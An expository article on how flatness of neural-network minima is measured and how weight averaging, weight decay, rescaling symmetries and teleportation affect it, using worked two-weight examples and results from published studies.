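# How weight averaging, AMSGrad and weight rescaling affect the flatness of trained neural networks

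## What flatness means and how it is measured

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The training loss is the average over the examples the network learns from. The test loss is the average over new examples, and it is the one that matters when the network is used.

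Each possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point in space, with the loss as the height above that point. Training moves the weights downhill. Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights w a small way in the opposite direction, to w − η∇L(w). The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice, almost everyone uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Ideally, training ends near a minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

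A large network has many minima with similar training loss but different shapes. A minimum is flat if the loss barely changes when the weights move a short distance, and sharp if the loss climbs steeply. The idea that flat minima make better networks goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) revived it in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained each of six networks twice, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both versions generally fitted the training data closely. The large-batch versions did worse on test data in all six cases (77.3% accuracy against 80.0% for one network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs) and ended at much sharper minima.

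Researchers have looked for ways to reach flatter minima that take little compute, including averaging the weights along the training run, switching optimisers, and rescaling the weights. Whether any of these works depends first on how "flat" is defined, and several definitions conflict.

### Curvature and the Hessian

On a one-dimensional curve the second derivative measures curvature. With many weights there is a second derivative for every pair of them, and the matrix of all these numbers is the Hessian, H. For a small change Δ in the weights, Taylor's expansion gives

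L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the gradient term drops out and the rise in loss is ½ΔᵀHΔ. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the same quantity as half the squared distance moved, times the curvature in the direction of the move.

How flat a minimum appears can depend on the direction of the step. For example, the loss L = ½(100x² + y²), with two weights x and y, has its minimum at the origin. Its Hessian has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 from the minimum along x raises the loss by ½ · 100 · 0.01 = 0.5. A step of the same length along y raises it by 0.005, a hundredth as much, and one halfway between the two axes raises it by about 0.25.

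The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the loss along a particular set of perpendicular directions, here x and y. The top eigenvalue, 100, is the largest curvature in any direction. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, 101. Dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature over random directions, 50.5.

The Hessian H of a real network is too large to write out, since with 100 million weights it would have 10¹⁶ entries. But software can compute the product Hv for any vector v without building H, and *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) gives the two standard methods that use such products.

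- For the top eigenvalue, power iteration starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales it to length one and repeats. In the bowl, a start at (1, 1) points along (100, 1) after one multiplication and along (10,000, 1) after two, so it swings quickly towards the steepest direction.
- For the trace, Hutchinson's method draws vectors whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and averages vᵀHv over them. Every such vector gives exactly 101 in the bowl. On a real Hessian, whose off-diagonal entries are not zero, single draws scatter around the trace and the average settles on it.

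### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

The Hessian describes an infinitesimally small neighbourhood, but real changes to the weights are finite. Many researchers therefore measure sharpness by moving the weights and recording how far the loss rises. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) sets out the two main versions. In their simplest forms, average-case sharpness is the expected rise in loss after adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ to every weight, and worst-case sharpness is the largest rise that any change to the weights of length at most ρ can produce.

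Near a minimum, and for small ρ, average-case sharpness is approximately ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian, and worst-case sharpness is approximately ½ρ² times its top eigenvalue. Away from a minimum, the gradient cancels out of the average because random noise points uphill as often as downhill, but worst-case sharpness is roughly ρ times the gradient's length. So if training stops short of a minimum, worst-case sharpness partly reflects how incomplete the training was.

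The top eigenvalue and the trace can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose network A has curvature 100 in one direction and 0.1 in 999 others, while network B has curvature 1 in all 1,000 directions. A is 100 times sharper than B when measured by top eigenvalue, but B is about five times sharper than A when measured by trace (1,000 against about 200).

Real networks look somewhat like A, since Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their large-batch minima rose steeply only within a small subspace, perhaps 5% of the whole, and stayed fairly flat in most other directions. When they confined the search for the worst change to 100 random directions, the sharpness of one large-batch CIFAR-10 network fell from 707 to 137 on their scale, and that of its small-batch twin fell from 29 to 2. The large-batch network was still the sharper of the two, but the ranking isn't guaranteed to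 stay the same in other cases.

The size of the perturbation may matter more than the choice between average and worst-case sharpness. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired four sharpness measures with four measures of model complexity and checked how well each pair accounted for the gap between test and training loss across many trained networks. They scaled each perturbation to the size of the weight it changed, because plain sharpness depends on the scale of the weights. Sharpness over a larger perturbation often did substantially better than sharpness over an infinitesimal one, which failed in some settings. Perturbation size usually mattered much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. A top eigenvalue alone is therefore rather weak evidence of how a network responds to changes of realistic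 size.

### The shifted-loss argument

The usual explanation for why the shape of the training loss matters for test data is that training and test examples are different samples, so the test loss should look like the training loss shifted slightly sideways. Training finds the bottom of the training surface, and the same point lies slightly up the wall of the test surface. In a flat valley, this shift raises the loss only a little. In the bowl above, a shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along x and by 0.005 along y.

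*ZENITH* (2026) bounds test loss minus training loss, at a minimum of the training loss, by half the top eigenvalue times the squared length of the shift. Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021) give a more careful version in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*. They approximate the test loss at the training minimum by the test loss at its own nearby minimum plus ½sᵀCs, where s is the shift between the two minima and C is the Hessian of the test loss, so only curvature along the shift adds to the test loss. The shift is unknown during training, so low curvature in every direction is the safe choice.

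Quite a lot has to hold for this to work:

- The test loss must have a minimum close to the training minimum, close enough for a quadratic to describe the ground between them.
- The two surfaces must have roughly the same shape, and the test surface must not simply sit higher.
- To favour the flatter of two networks, the shift must also be about equally long for both. A shift three times as long cancels a ninefold advantage in curvature.

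The condition on length matters because a minimum can move further where the curvature λ is lower. If new data only add a slope g to the surface ½λx², its minimum moves by g/λ.

Measurements give mixed support to the idea that the test loss is a shifted copy of the training loss. *Asymmetric Valleys* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2019) compared the two along one direction through a trained image network, after removing their difference in height. Sliding the test curve by 0.4 cut the largest mismatch from 0.223 to 0.0335, which is good support for the idea on ordinary test data. Bradley and colleagues also found nearby test minima. In one network (VGG16), the shift term contributed more to the test loss than the height of the test minimum did, and the shift grew longer as they tuned SGD towards flatter minima, though the total penalty still fell. In another (ResNet10), the shift grew shorter, but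 the training loss was more sharply curved than the test loss, so the shapes did not match.

The sideways-shift picture fits even less well when the test data come from changed conditions. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) plotted the loss of an image network on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise. Heavy noise flattened the surface and raised the test loss overall, which a sideways shift would not do. The result covers only one network and one kind of corruption, but it suggests that the argument is more reliable for new samples from the same source than for extrapolation.

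A quadratic approximation is symmetric about the minimum, so the Hessian also cannot show whether the loss rises faster on one side than on the other. He et al. trained three image networks on two datasets, five times each, and in every case found directions in which the loss rose much faster on one side.

### The stability limit and the edge of stability

The learning rate η also affects sharpness. Let the loss be ½λx², with curvature λ. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent takes x to x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x, and t steps take it to (1 − ηλ)ᵗx. This shrinks towards zero only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η. Above that limit, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

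In the two-weight bowl, the steep direction sets the limit at η = 0.02. With η = 0.019, each step turns x into −0.9x and the oscillation dies away. With η = 0.021, the factor is −1.1, and after ten steps x is 2.6 times as far from the minimum, even though y is still converging. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, raises the limit on curvature to 3.8/η in the common Polyak form with a setting of 0.9.

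Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with gradients over the full dataset and found that the top eigenvalue tended to keep rising for as long as the step size allowed. In one network, under vanishingly small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. At ordinary learning rates, it rose to the limit of 2/η and then hovered there or just above, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but still fell over the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate partway through a run, from 2/200 to 2/300, the eigenvalue immediately began rising again and stopped only at the new limit of 300.

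The algebra above predicts that training diverges at that point. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why it doesn't, using one more term of the Taylor expansion. When the weights have swung a distance x along the steepest direction, the gradient includes a part proportional to x, which changes sign with each swing, and a part equal to ½x² times the gradient of the top eigenvalue, which does not. Gradient descent moves against both. The first part averages out, while the second pushes the weights towards lower curvature on every swing. Growing oscillations therefore bring the top eigenvalue back under 2/η, after which the oscillations fade and the eigenvalue starts rising again. The learning rate thus limits the curvature, and doubling the learning rate halves the limit.

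With small batches, the 2/η ceiling applies to batch sharpness, which is the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, showed that batch sharpness settles at 2/η under SGD, while the top Hessian eigenvalue of the full loss settles lower, and lower still with smaller batches. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive a gap of ηβσ²/(4α) between that eigenvalue and 2/η. Here σ² is the gradient noise along the steepest direction, α is the rate at which training sharpens the minimum, and β is the strength of the effect that pushes sharpness back down. Smaller batches have noisier gradients and so a wider gap, which offers a mechanism for the older finding that small batches lead to flatter minima than large ones.

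For an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which gives each weight its own step size, the stability limit applies to preconditioned sharpness, the curvature after rescaling by those step sizes. Sharpness also does not always climb steadily during training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 93 and 170 million weights and saw the top eigenvalues start high and then drop steeply. The stability limit still explains why practitioners raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, when the landscape is too sharp for large steps.

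All this complicates comparisons between training methods. Two runs with different learning rates or batch sizes can differ in sharpness for that reason alone.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) makes flatness an explicit goal, so it is the natural baseline for methods that need less computation. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the ordinary objective with min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε), which seeks weights for which even the highest loss within distance ρ is low. Solving the inner maximum exactly would take too much computation, so SAM takes one step of length ρ in the direction of the gradient, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*,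 point out that each update needs a second forward and backward pass, which roughly doubles the computation for training. Foret and colleagues allowed for this by giving ordinary training up to twice as many passes over the data, and SAM still cut the test error of one CIFAR-10 network from 2.2% to 1.6%. The measure of sharpness that SAM lowers depends on the batch size. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, proved that, for small ρ and small learning rates, SAM with full-data gradients favours minima where the Hessian has a low top eigenvalue, while SAM with one example per batch favours minima where it has a low trace.

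### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers credit flat networks with "robustness", a word that covers at least three outcomes. Flatness bears on each of them differently.

A network's weights stay fixed when it is applied to a new kind of data, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to label sketches. The shifted-loss argument applies here only to the extent that the new data shift the loss surface sideways without reshaping or raising it.

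An adversarial input is one that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the network gets it wrong. Flatness concerns changes to the weights instead. A loss can be flat in the weights but steep in the inputs, so any link between flatness and resistance to adversarial inputs needs a separate argument.

The most direct case is a change to the weights themselves, as in post-training quantisation, which stores every weight at lower precision, or fine-tuning, which trains the weights further on new data. The Taylor expansion applies directly here: the loss on the original task rises by about half the squared distance moved, times the curvature in that direction. Watts and colleagues caution that whoever trains the original network usually does not know which direction later changes will take, and that low curvature at the minimum does not guarantee a small rise in loss once the weights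 move beyond the region where a quadratic fits.

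## Rescaling the weights

Most measures of flatness depend on the sizes of the weights, and in many networks those sizes can change without changing what the network computes. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the product w₁w₂ should be 1. The loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights with product 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs describe the same model.

At any of these minima, the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on the diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The top eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The second point is about fifty times sharper by this measure, but the two models give the same output for every input.

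The extra sharpness matters if something later disturbs the weights by a fixed amount. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the loss by 0.005 at (1, 1) and by 0.5 at (10, 0.1). But the extra sharpness doesn't affect accuracy on new data, as the shifted-loss argument shows. Suppose the loss on new data is lowest where the product of the weights is 1.1. The nearest new minimum is about 0.07 away from (1, 1), but only 0.01 away from (10, 0.1). Half the curvature times the squared shift is 0.005 in both cases, because the shorter shift at the sharper point exactly offsets its higher curvature.

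### From two weights to whole networks

Many networks pass each layer's output through a rectifier, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a rectifier's input is multiplied by a positive factor α, so is its output. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged, a property called rescaling symmetry.

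*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows how rescaling changes measures of flatness. When one layer's weights are multiplied by α and another's are divided by α, the Hessian block for the enlarged layer shrinks by a factor of α², the block for the reduced layer grows by α², and the block linking the two stays the same. Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has an equivalent minimum whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue and trace. In deeper networks, rescaling can often increase most of the non-zero eigenvalues at once.

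Other definitions fail in other ways:

- If flatness means the volume of the connected low-loss region around a minimum, that volume is infinite for every minimum, so all of them tie.
- If it means the highest loss within a fixed radius, one can shrink the first layer until the radius reaches the point where that layer is zero. The network there gives the same answer to every input, so the loss is high.

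Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with the version that Keskar and colleagues used, which searches only a random subspace.

They accepted that the flat minima found by ordinary training tend to generalise better, but concluded that flatness has no meaning apart from a particular way of writing down the weights. A network that generalises well can be sharp, so sharpness alone cannot explain why a network generalises badly.

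Rescaling can make a badly generalising network look flatter, but only up to a limit. In the two-weight model, the trace of the Hessian can't go below 2, its value at (1, 1). For two layers whose parts of the Hessian have traces A and B, rescaling by α changes the total trace to A/α² + α²B, which never falls below 2√(AB). Each function therefore has a flattest version under this kind of rescaling, and comparing the flattest versions of two networks would remove the ambiguity that rescaling causes. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) examines whether a lower limit of this sort prevents some badly generalising networks from being the flattest that fit the training data.

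### Layers followed by normalisation

Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, removes even that lower limit. It takes each channel of a layer's output, subtracts the average over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. If the layer's weights double, its outputs and their standard deviation double too, so the factor cancels and no other layer has to compensate.

For such weights, L(cw) = L(w) for any positive c. Differentiating both sides twice with respect to w gives c²H(cw) = H(w), so H(cw) = H(w)/c². Multiplying the weights by c therefore divides the curvature by c², so one can make the minimum as flat or as sharp as one wants by choosing c.

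Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, checked this on an 18-layer image network that they had trained to withstand adversarial inputs. Doubling the weights of all the convolutional layers, each of which feeds into batch normalisation, lowered the top eigenvalue from 1990 to 505, and halving the original weights raised it to 7936. An exact inverse-square law would give 497.5 and 7960, but a small discrepancy is expected because the remaining parameters were not rescaled. The error rate under attack was 62.8% in all three cases.

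So the scale of the weights alone can change the most common measure of sharpness fifteenfold. A comparison of top eigenvalues between two training methods is hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the weights.

### Measures that allow for scale

The obvious fix is to scale each perturbation with the size of the weights. Li and colleagues proposed filter normalisation in 2018 for plotting the loss along random directions. A filter is the group of weights that produces one channel of a convolutional layer's output, and the method rescales each filter's part of the random direction to have the same length as the filter. Doubling a filter's weights then doubles the perturbations to them, and the plot doesn't change.

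Someone still has to judge the resulting plot by eye. Stutz and colleagues compared plots normalised by filter with plots normalised by layer. The filter-normalised plots generally looked flatter, mainly because the steps were shorter (for their baseline network, an average length of 21.49 against 33.13).

To measure flatness, they limited the perturbation in each layer to a fraction ξ of the norm of that layer's weights and recorded the rise in loss on adversarial inputs. For the original, halved and doubled networks, the average-case rise was 1.21, 1.36 and 1.27, and the worst-case rise was 6.48, 6.50 and 6.49. They attributed the differences to randomness in the calculation.

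This measure has two weaknesses:

- The worst-case figure is noisy between training runs. When they trained the same baseline again, it came out at 5.1.
- The measure is only safe against rescaling a whole layer. In a rectifier network one can also multiply the weights into a single neuron by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10. That changes each layer's total length unevenly, and with it the perturbation allowed to all the other neurons.

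Adaptive sharpness accounts for the rescaling of single neurons by making each weight's perturbation proportional to that weight's magnitude, as Cheng and colleagues did. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues built adaptive sharpness into ASAM, a variant of SAM. The measure multiplies the Hessian entry for weights i and j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the two-weight model, this turns the Hessian into a matrix of ones at every minimum, so the top eigenvalue is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

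Adaptive sharpness is still not invariant to every symmetry. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers for large models, lists rotations as symmetries alongside rescalings. If no rectifier separates two weight matrices, one can rotate the first and undo the rotation in the second. The function stays the same, but individual weights grow or shrink, so adaptive sharpness generally changes. The perturbations used to measure adaptive sharpness also never change a weight that is exactly zero.

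A more general approach uses the Fisher information matrix G to measure distance by how much the network's predictions change. Each entry of G is the average product of two partial derivatives of the log-probability that the network assigns to an answer. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H. A change of coordinates multiplies G and H by the same factors, which cancel in the trace, so this sharpness should not change under any smooth change that preserves the function.

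The proof requires G to have an inverse, but G is zero along any direction in which rescaling the weights leaves the predictions unchanged. The exact measure is therefore undefined for the very networks that prompted the problem. In practice, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal entries and add a small constant to those of G before dividing, and they state that this version is only approximately invariant. In the two-weight model, with unit noise on the output and a constant of 0.01, their formula changes from 1.98 at (1, 1) to 1.50 at (10, 0.1), a much smaller change than from 2 to 100.

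Correcting a flatness measure for the scale of the weights removes an artefact, but does not guarantee that the measure will predict generalisation. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used two measures that layerwise rescaling does not change. The Fisher–Rao norm multiplies gradients by weights, so changes of scale cancel. Relative flatness combines only the final layer's curvature and weight sizes. The researchers trained three types of image network with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. Networks trained with these techniques often reached sharper minima but generalised better. Among networks trained with none of them, flatter minima were associated with smaller gaps between training and test performance.

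### When a change of scale affects training

Rescaling a finished network doesn't change its predictions, but rescaling a network during training affects how it trains from then on, because the learning rate doesn't adjust to the size of the weights. In the two-weight model, gradient descent is stable near (1, 1) for learning rates up to 1, but near (10, 0.1) only for rates up to about 0.02.

What happens next depends on the learning rate η. Write r for the remaining error, w₁w₂ − 1. One step of gradient descent multiplies w₁² − w₂², the imbalance between the two weights, by 1 − η²r². With small steps this factor is so close to 1 that the imbalance hardly changes, and a run that starts unbalanced ends at an unbalanced, sharp minimum. Just above the stability limit, the weights oscillate, r stays away from zero, and the imbalance wears down until the minimum is flat enough for the learning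 rate. (Far above the limit, training can simply diverge.)

In this model both runs learn the same function, because only one function fits the data. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, so rescaling the weights partway through training may lead it to a different function. Rescaling can improve accuracy on new data only through such a change, and a lower eigenvalue straight after rescaling is not evidence of one.

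### Weight decay and norm control

Weight decay, the most common way of controlling the size of the weights, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. It helps even in layers followed by batch normalisation, which is puzzling at first because the size of the weights in those layers has no effect on the outputs.

The usual explanation for the effect of rescaling the weights is that it changes the effective learning rate. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2021) set out the reasoning in *Weight Rescaling*. Since changing the length of the weights doesn't change the loss, the gradient is always perpendicular to them. By Pythagoras, a step of plain SGD then adds η²‖g‖² to the squared length of the weights, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, so without weight decay they can only grow. As they grow, the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/‖w‖. Only the direction of the weights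 affects the loss, and each step turns it by an angle of roughly η‖g‖/‖w‖, which is proportional to η/‖w‖². Doubling the weights therefore has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by four.

Weight decay has two opposing effects on flatness. Shrinking the weights immediately raises the top eigenvalue, by the inverse-square law. It also raises the effective learning rate, which lowers the limit on the scale-free curvature that the network can sustain, so later training should move towards functions that are flatter by scale-free measures. The measurements of Mason-Williams and colleagues give this second effect little support, since weight decay was among the training aids that often led to sharper minima under their scale-free measures.

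The strength of the decay needs tuning. Liu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. With SGD and momentum, a coefficient of 0.0005 worked well and 0.005 did serious damage. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay separately from the gradient, 0.05 made almost no difference and only 0.5 clearly helped. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, which cancels much of the effect of smaller weights. They also found that, under SGD, applying decay for all 200 epochs (passes through the training data) led to overfitting after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 60, but applying it for only the first 60 epochs did not.

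They instead rescale the weights directly, dividing each filter's weights by their length every τ steps so that the length returns to 1. In the main experiments, τ is between 10 and 50. Rescaling keeps the effective learning rate from drifting and doesn't change the network's predictions at the moment it is applied. The output layer is an exception, because no normalisation follows it. Rescaling that layer changes how confident the predictions are, and it can also change the predicted class, because the weights for each class are rescaled separately.

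They compared rescaling with weight decay on three networks and three image datasets, under both SGD with momentum and Adam, with three runs of each combination. Mean accuracy was 76.9% with rescaling and 75.2% with weight decay. The gain averaged 2.7 points under Adam and 0.6 under SGD, where weight decay was slightly ahead in two of the nine settings. Some of the advantage may reflect a weak baseline, because the search for the best decay coefficient went no higher than 0.005.

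AdamP, a variant of Adam, also controls the size of the weights, by removing the part of each update that would lengthen them. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the 18-layer network reached 57.7% with AdamW, 62.1% with AdamP and 62.2% with AdamW plus rescaling. AdamP and rescaling work differently but gave almost the same improvement, which suggests that the improvement comes from controlling the size of the weights.

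Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and gradients but not sharpness, so it is unknown whether either method leads to flatter minima. Comparing top eigenvalues would not answer the question, because fixing the length of the weights changes the eigenvalue regardless of what the network has learned. They also tested the methods only on computer vision and left transformers, the design behind current language models, for future work.

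### Teleportation

Weight decay and rescaling to unit length shrink or stretch each filter as a whole. Teleportation pauses training, uses the symmetries to search for weights that give the same loss and have some desired property, switches to them, and resumes training.

Rescaling was originally meant to speed up training. In *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) moved to the point with the largest gradient so that later steps would lower the loss faster. They reported quicker convergence on test functions, small regressions and handwritten digits. Choosing the largest gradient tends to reduce flatness. In the two-weight model, the squared length of the gradient is r²(w₁² + w₂²), so for a given error it is largest where the curvature is greatest.

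It also has no maximum there, since w₁ can grow without limit while w₂ shrinks. Mishkin, Bietti and Gower (2024), in *Level Set Teleportation*, note that the search is ill-posed for neural networks for this kind of reason. They proved that even on well-behaved convex problems, teleportation need not speed up gradient descent in the worst case. It provably helps when the Hessian changes slowly enough, and mainly once the loss is close to its minimum.

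Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2023) applied the method to flatness in *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries*. They first trained 100 three-layer networks on each of three image datasets and compared sharpness with validation loss, the loss on held-out examples. The correlations were 0.70, 0.79 and 0.90. These figures probably overstate the link, because their sharpness formula averages the loss at nearby points without subtracting the loss at the minimum. A network with a higher loss at its minimum therefore counts as sharper, even if its minimum is just as flat.

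The intervention is more informative than the correlations. During training with SGD on CIFAR-10, the weights were teleported once, at epoch 20, to either a flatter or a sharper point, and the results were averaged over five runs. Moving to a flatter point improved the validation loss slightly, while moving to a sharper point had no effect. If sharpness at epoch 20 strongly influenced what the network learned afterwards, moving to a sharper point should have done some harm. Possibly it didn't because later training gradually undid the change, as large steps do to the imbalance in the two-weight model.

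However, the effect of sharpness is hard to isolate in this experiment. The transformation multiplies a hidden layer by a matrix and adjusts the next layer to compensate, but for these networks the adjustment is approximate and preserves the loss only on the batch used to compute it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the resulting errors act like a warm restart, a temporary disruption that can itself help training. The method has also seen little use at scale. *Continual Optimization with Symmetry Teleportation for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) counts only a few earlier works, one of them designed for networks of about three layers.

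They got a larger effect from a different property, how sharply the set of equivalent minima bends. Teleporting to points where the set bends more lowered the validation loss, while teleporting to points where it bends less raised the loss. This property may be partly related to flatness. In the two-weight model, the minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, whose curvature at any point is 2/(w₁² + w₂²)^{3/2}. The curve therefore bends most at (1, 1), where the loss is also flattest.

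## How weight averaging works and why it can look flatter

Weight averaging saves a network's weights at several points in one training run and averages each weight across those points. This changes the function the network computes, unlike teleportation, which changes the weights but keeps the function the same. Ruppert proposed the idea for stochastic optimisation in 1988, and Polyak and Juditsky analysed it in 1992. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) turned it into a practical method for neural networks, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), and argued that it finds much flatter solutions than SGD. However, an averaged network can look flatter for several reasons, some of which involve no change in curvature.

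### The algorithms

SWA has four steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, often for about 75% of the planned epochs.
2. Continue with a learning rate that stays fairly high. It can be constant, or it can fall over a few epochs, jump back up and repeat.
3. Add the current weights w to a running average, once per epoch under a constant rate or at the lowest point of each cycle. If w̄ is the average of n sets of weights so far, the new average is (n·w̄ + w)/(n + 1).
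4. At the end, pass the training data through the averaged network once to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics.

The running average is kept as a separate copy of the weights, so it doesn't affect training. A network with batch normalisation stores a mean and standard deviation for each channel to use after training. These stored values describe the outputs of the individual networks along the run, which differ from the averaged network's outputs, so the values need to be recomputed after averaging.

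The formula in step 3 gives every saved set of weights the same influence. An exponential moving average (EMA) favours recent weights instead:

w̄(t) = γw(t) + (1 − γ)w̄(t − 1),

where γ is between 0 and 1. Weights from j updates ago count for γ(1 − γ)ʲ, so the average reaches back over roughly 1/γ updates.

Latest weight averaging (LAWA) gives equal influence to the last k checkpoints, saved τ steps apart, and drops older ones:

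w̄(t) = [w(t) + w(t − τ) + … + w(t − (k − 1)τ)]/k.

*Stop Wasting My Time!* (2022), the original paper on LAWA, averaged the latest k = 6 checkpoints, saved once per epoch, and reported worse results with k above 16. *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training* (2023) adapted the method to language models by taking checkpoints many steps apart. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that a window of around 1% of the training budget consistently worked best across a range of tasks.

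### Lower loss without lower curvature

If a valley has loss L = ½ · 100x² and training saves weights at x = 0.1 and x = −0.1, each has a loss of 0.5. Their average, x = 0, has a loss of 0. The curvature is 100 everywhere in the valley, so averaging lowers the loss without moving the weights to a flatter region.

In any quadratic valley, the mean loss of the saved networks exceeds the loss of the averaged network by the mean of ½dᵀHd, where d is a saved network's displacement from the average and H is the Hessian of the loss. Averaging therefore helps most when the saved weights are spread out along directions in which the loss curves sharply.

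Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so SGD at a constant learning rate keeps circling the minimum without settling there, and its checkpoints end up spread around it. *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues, 2023) uses a quadratic model in which the weights lie on an ellipsoid around the minimum, with a size proportional to the square root of the learning rate. With millions of weights, a single checkpoint almost never lands near the centre, but averaging many checkpoints gives a point closer to it.

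Weight averaging can improve accuracy a lot. Izmailov and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a harder, 100-class version of CIFAR-10, at a constant learning rate of 0.05 for 300 epochs. The individual networks were about 65% accurate, but averaging the weights of those from epoch 140 onwards produced a network that was 81.7% accurate.

A gain like this is not evidence of flatness. In *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) model the end of training as noise around a quadratic minimum. The curvature in this model is fixed, yet averaging still lowers the expected loss. They also describe an earlier disagreement about why SWA works. Some researchers credit wide minima, whereas Guo and colleagues found that the benefit depends heavily on how far SGD has converged before averaging starts, and attributed it mainly to reduced variance.

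### How a plot can mislead

A common way to show flatness is to move the weights away from where training ended and plot the loss. In the quadratic valley, moving 0.1 outward from x = 0.1 raises the loss by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. Moving 0.1 from the centre, where the averaged network sits, raises it by only 0.5, so the averaged network looks three times flatter even though the curvature is the same at both points.

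The difference comes from the slope at x = 0.1. Moving 0.1 outward from there raises the loss by 1.5 and moving 0.1 inward lowers it by 0.5, so the mean change is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, the same as at the centre. A worst-case measure still shows a difference because it uses only the increase of 1.5.

Izmailov and colleagues supported their claim with two kinds of plot, and this objection applies mainly to the one that follows the straight line through the SGD and SWA solutions. In that plot, the SGD solution sits at the edge of a wide flat region, beside a steep wall. But the SGD solution is off-centre along this line, so some of this contrast would appear even in a perfectly quadratic valley.

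The other plot shows the loss along ten random directions from each solution, and the loss rises more slowly around the SWA solution. Slope mostly cancels out over random directions, so this is better evidence that the local shape differs. However, the plot doesn't adjust for the sizes of the weights, and weight size alone can change the curvature.

Two networks can also lie in the same basin even when the plot around one looks wider. In one experiment, He and colleagues drew random-direction plots for a network trained with large batches and for the same network after further training with small ones. The second plot looked wider, but there was no loss barrier along the straight line between the two networks, so both lay in the same basin.

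### When the curvature really changes

If the loss is not quadratic, its curvature varies from place to place, so moving to the middle of a valley by averaging can lower or raise it. For L = ½x² + x⁴, the curvature is 1 + 12x², which is 4 at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 but 1 at their average. For L = √(1 + x²), whose walls straighten out as they rise, the curvature is about 0.35 at x = 1 and x = −1 but 1 at their average.

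Asymmetric valleys are a more specific reason to expect flatter solutions. He et al. call a direction asymmetric if the slope stays below a value p on one side of the minimum and above c times p on the other, with c greater than 1, over some range of distances from the minimum. In one 110-layer network, the slope was below 0.2 on one side and above 1.5 on the other at distances between 1.2 and 2.5.

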